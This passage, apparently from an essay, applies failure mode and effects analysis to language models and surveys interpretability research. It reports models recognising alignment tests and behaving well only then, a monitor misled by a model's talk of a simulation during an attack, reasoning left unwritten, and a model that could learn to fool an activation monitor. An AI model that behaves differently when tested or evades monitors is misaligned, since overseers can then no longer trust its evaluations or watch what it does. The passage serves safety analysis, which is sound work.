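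In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December, Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues on the team report similarly poor results for unlearning. They still consider sparse autoencoders powerful for discovering things nobody had thought of, such as the features a model uses to distinguish familiar people from unfamiliar ones. But they think researchers who already know what they want to study do better to collect examples of it.

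This is more favourable to FMEA than the title of the earlier post suggests. To build a probe for harmful intent, someone has to name harmful intent and label examples of it, so the probe can only find a failure that someone has already listed. A safety analyst would want learned features to find failures that nobody has listed. The auditing game gives some evidence that they can, though not that they would find every one.

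Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic found that the model's rate of misbehaviour on the company's existing alignment tests had fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Researchers found a direction in the activations that represented this recognition, and when they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate of misbehaviour rose to roughly 8%.

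The best method for finding the direction was a steering vector, computed here as the difference in activations between a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders did not beat it, despite years of research on them. Subtracting a direction can disturb a model in other ways, so researchers also have to show that this disturbance did not cause the extra misbehaviour. Nanda and colleagues call this check a core difficulty.

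Natural language autoencoders can reveal the same kind of recognition without changing the model. According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, they picked up signs that Claude had recognised an evaluation on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test. Nobody can check such a figure directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether it varied as expected. The signs were more common in tests than in real use, and rarer when the researchers rewrote test prompts to be more realistic.

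### Two leading teams change course

Nanda and colleagues used these experiences to explain why their team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They were disappointed with their own and others' progress. Dictionaries still had substantial errors that showed no sign of disappearing, and self-repair made the results of interventions hard to interpret. Models designed to be interpretable seemed unlikely to become efficient enough for the most capable systems. Those systems now also write long chains of reasoning and use other software, so explaining how one token is computed covers very little of what they do.

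At the same time, newer models had started to show behaviour worth investigating, such as recognising tests and exploiting mistakes in their scoring. The team therefore adopted what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Researchers choose a problem that matters for safety and a measurable proxy task, such as finding a planted objective or predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. They try prompting, probes and steering before more complex methods.

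Nanda and colleagues do not rule out fully reverse-engineering a model some day, and describe it as one bet among several. In an interview about the race to read AI minds, Nanda was blunter and saw no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give "robust guarantees", the kind of claim an FMEA supports.

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later. Its work on features and attribution graphs had done much to make full decomposition seem possible. Jack Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus on breaking networks into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now prioritises work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The two main applications are monitoring for misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted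 behaviour. The team also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

One reason to monitor model internals is that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models are doing. Jack Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down how, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Monitors can also be misled by what a model does write. Anthropic tested a new program that monitors written reasoning and found that it would have missed Mythos 5's PyPI attack, because the model's references to a simulation led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring. A monitor that reads activations would not have to rely on the model's own account, but the weak results from the incident investigation suggest that such monitors still need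 a lot of work.

The other reason is that as models cause more real incidents, developers have to explain publicly what went wrong, and the explanation often depends on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

### The case for full decomposition

Supporters of full decomposition can reply that the disappointing results came mainly from dictionaries, and that researchers can now study a network's own neurons and circuits, as Cammarata proposes. Google DeepMind announced its change of course before the neuron results of October and November 2026, so it could not have taken them into account. Anthropic published its own change of course only weeks after those results, and ten days after Shone and Dunlap's work appeared on one of Anthropic's blogs.

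Analyzing neurons instead of features removes reconstruction error as an obstacle. It helps less with self-repair and the number of interactions, and long chains of reasoning are just as much of a problem.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum critique, also objects to how the pragmatic approach measures success. It argues that comparing interpretability with methods that ignore a model's internals selects for whatever improves the measured result, whether or not it produces understanding. Its example is natural language autoencoders, whose statements may be invented and give a reader no way to tell which part of an activation led to them. In the Alignment Forum discussion of the DeepMind post, one commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories, so planning for results in ten years may exclude the most important science. Others answered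 that most progress comes from modest improvements, which could substantially reduce the risks from AI.

testingthewaters goes back to the field's original aims. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues hoped that reverse-engineering would help to explain known safety problems, identify new ones and anticipate those of future models. Root-cause analysis serves the first aim directly. For the other two, somebody has to look where no problem has yet appeared, and a team that picks its tasks from current incidents has little reason to do so.

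For developers who have to release a model next month, the pragmatic approach is probably the better use of effort, since its methods have produced usable results and full decomposition has not. But the simpler tools that perform best in these comparisons do not replace an FMEA, because people use each of them to answer a question they already had. Barez and colleagues therefore treat pragmatic and ambitious research as separate orientations with different goals.

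### Adding internal findings to a functional worksheet

Analysts do not need internal components to use any of this. They can take the functional approach to FMEA and list what a model and the processes around it are supposed to do. Internal analysis can then fill in causes, suggest ways of detecting a failure, and occasionally add a failure mode that the analyst had missed. A worksheet for a language model might include these rows:

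| Function | Failure mode | Mechanism or cause | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply in the user's language | Replies in another language | Translated prompts paired with untranslated replies in training | Check the reply's language; look for earlier signs in the activations |
| Withhold knowledge of cyberattacks | Gives the knowledge to a user | Unlearning hid the knowledge instead of removing it | Compare neurons before and after unlearning |
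| Measure misbehaviour before release | Measured rate is too low | Model recognises the test | Repeat the test with the recognition suppressed |
| Show reasoning to a monitor | Written reasoning omits a plan to deceive | Unknown | Read activations with a natural language autoencoder |

Knowing the cause helps most with the first row, because developers can correct the training examples instead of adding a filter that catches foreign-language replies. Without the evidence from the neurons, a developer might have believed that the knowledge was gone and left out the second row, or rated its failure as too improbable to matter.

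The third row concerns a test rather than the model. Sonnet 4.5's tests read too low, like the gas tank's sensor A. This error would affect every other row that lists "alignment tests" under detection, so the analyst should also enter it in the table of common causes.

The detection entries are the least certain. Nobody knows how often an activation monitor misses a plan to deceive, because researchers have no independent record of what models leave unsaid. For a pressure alarm, an engineer can look up the failure rate. Developers could also make the monitor unreliable by training against it. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* warns that a model rewarded for activations that decode into harmless text may learn to produce them whatever it is about to do.
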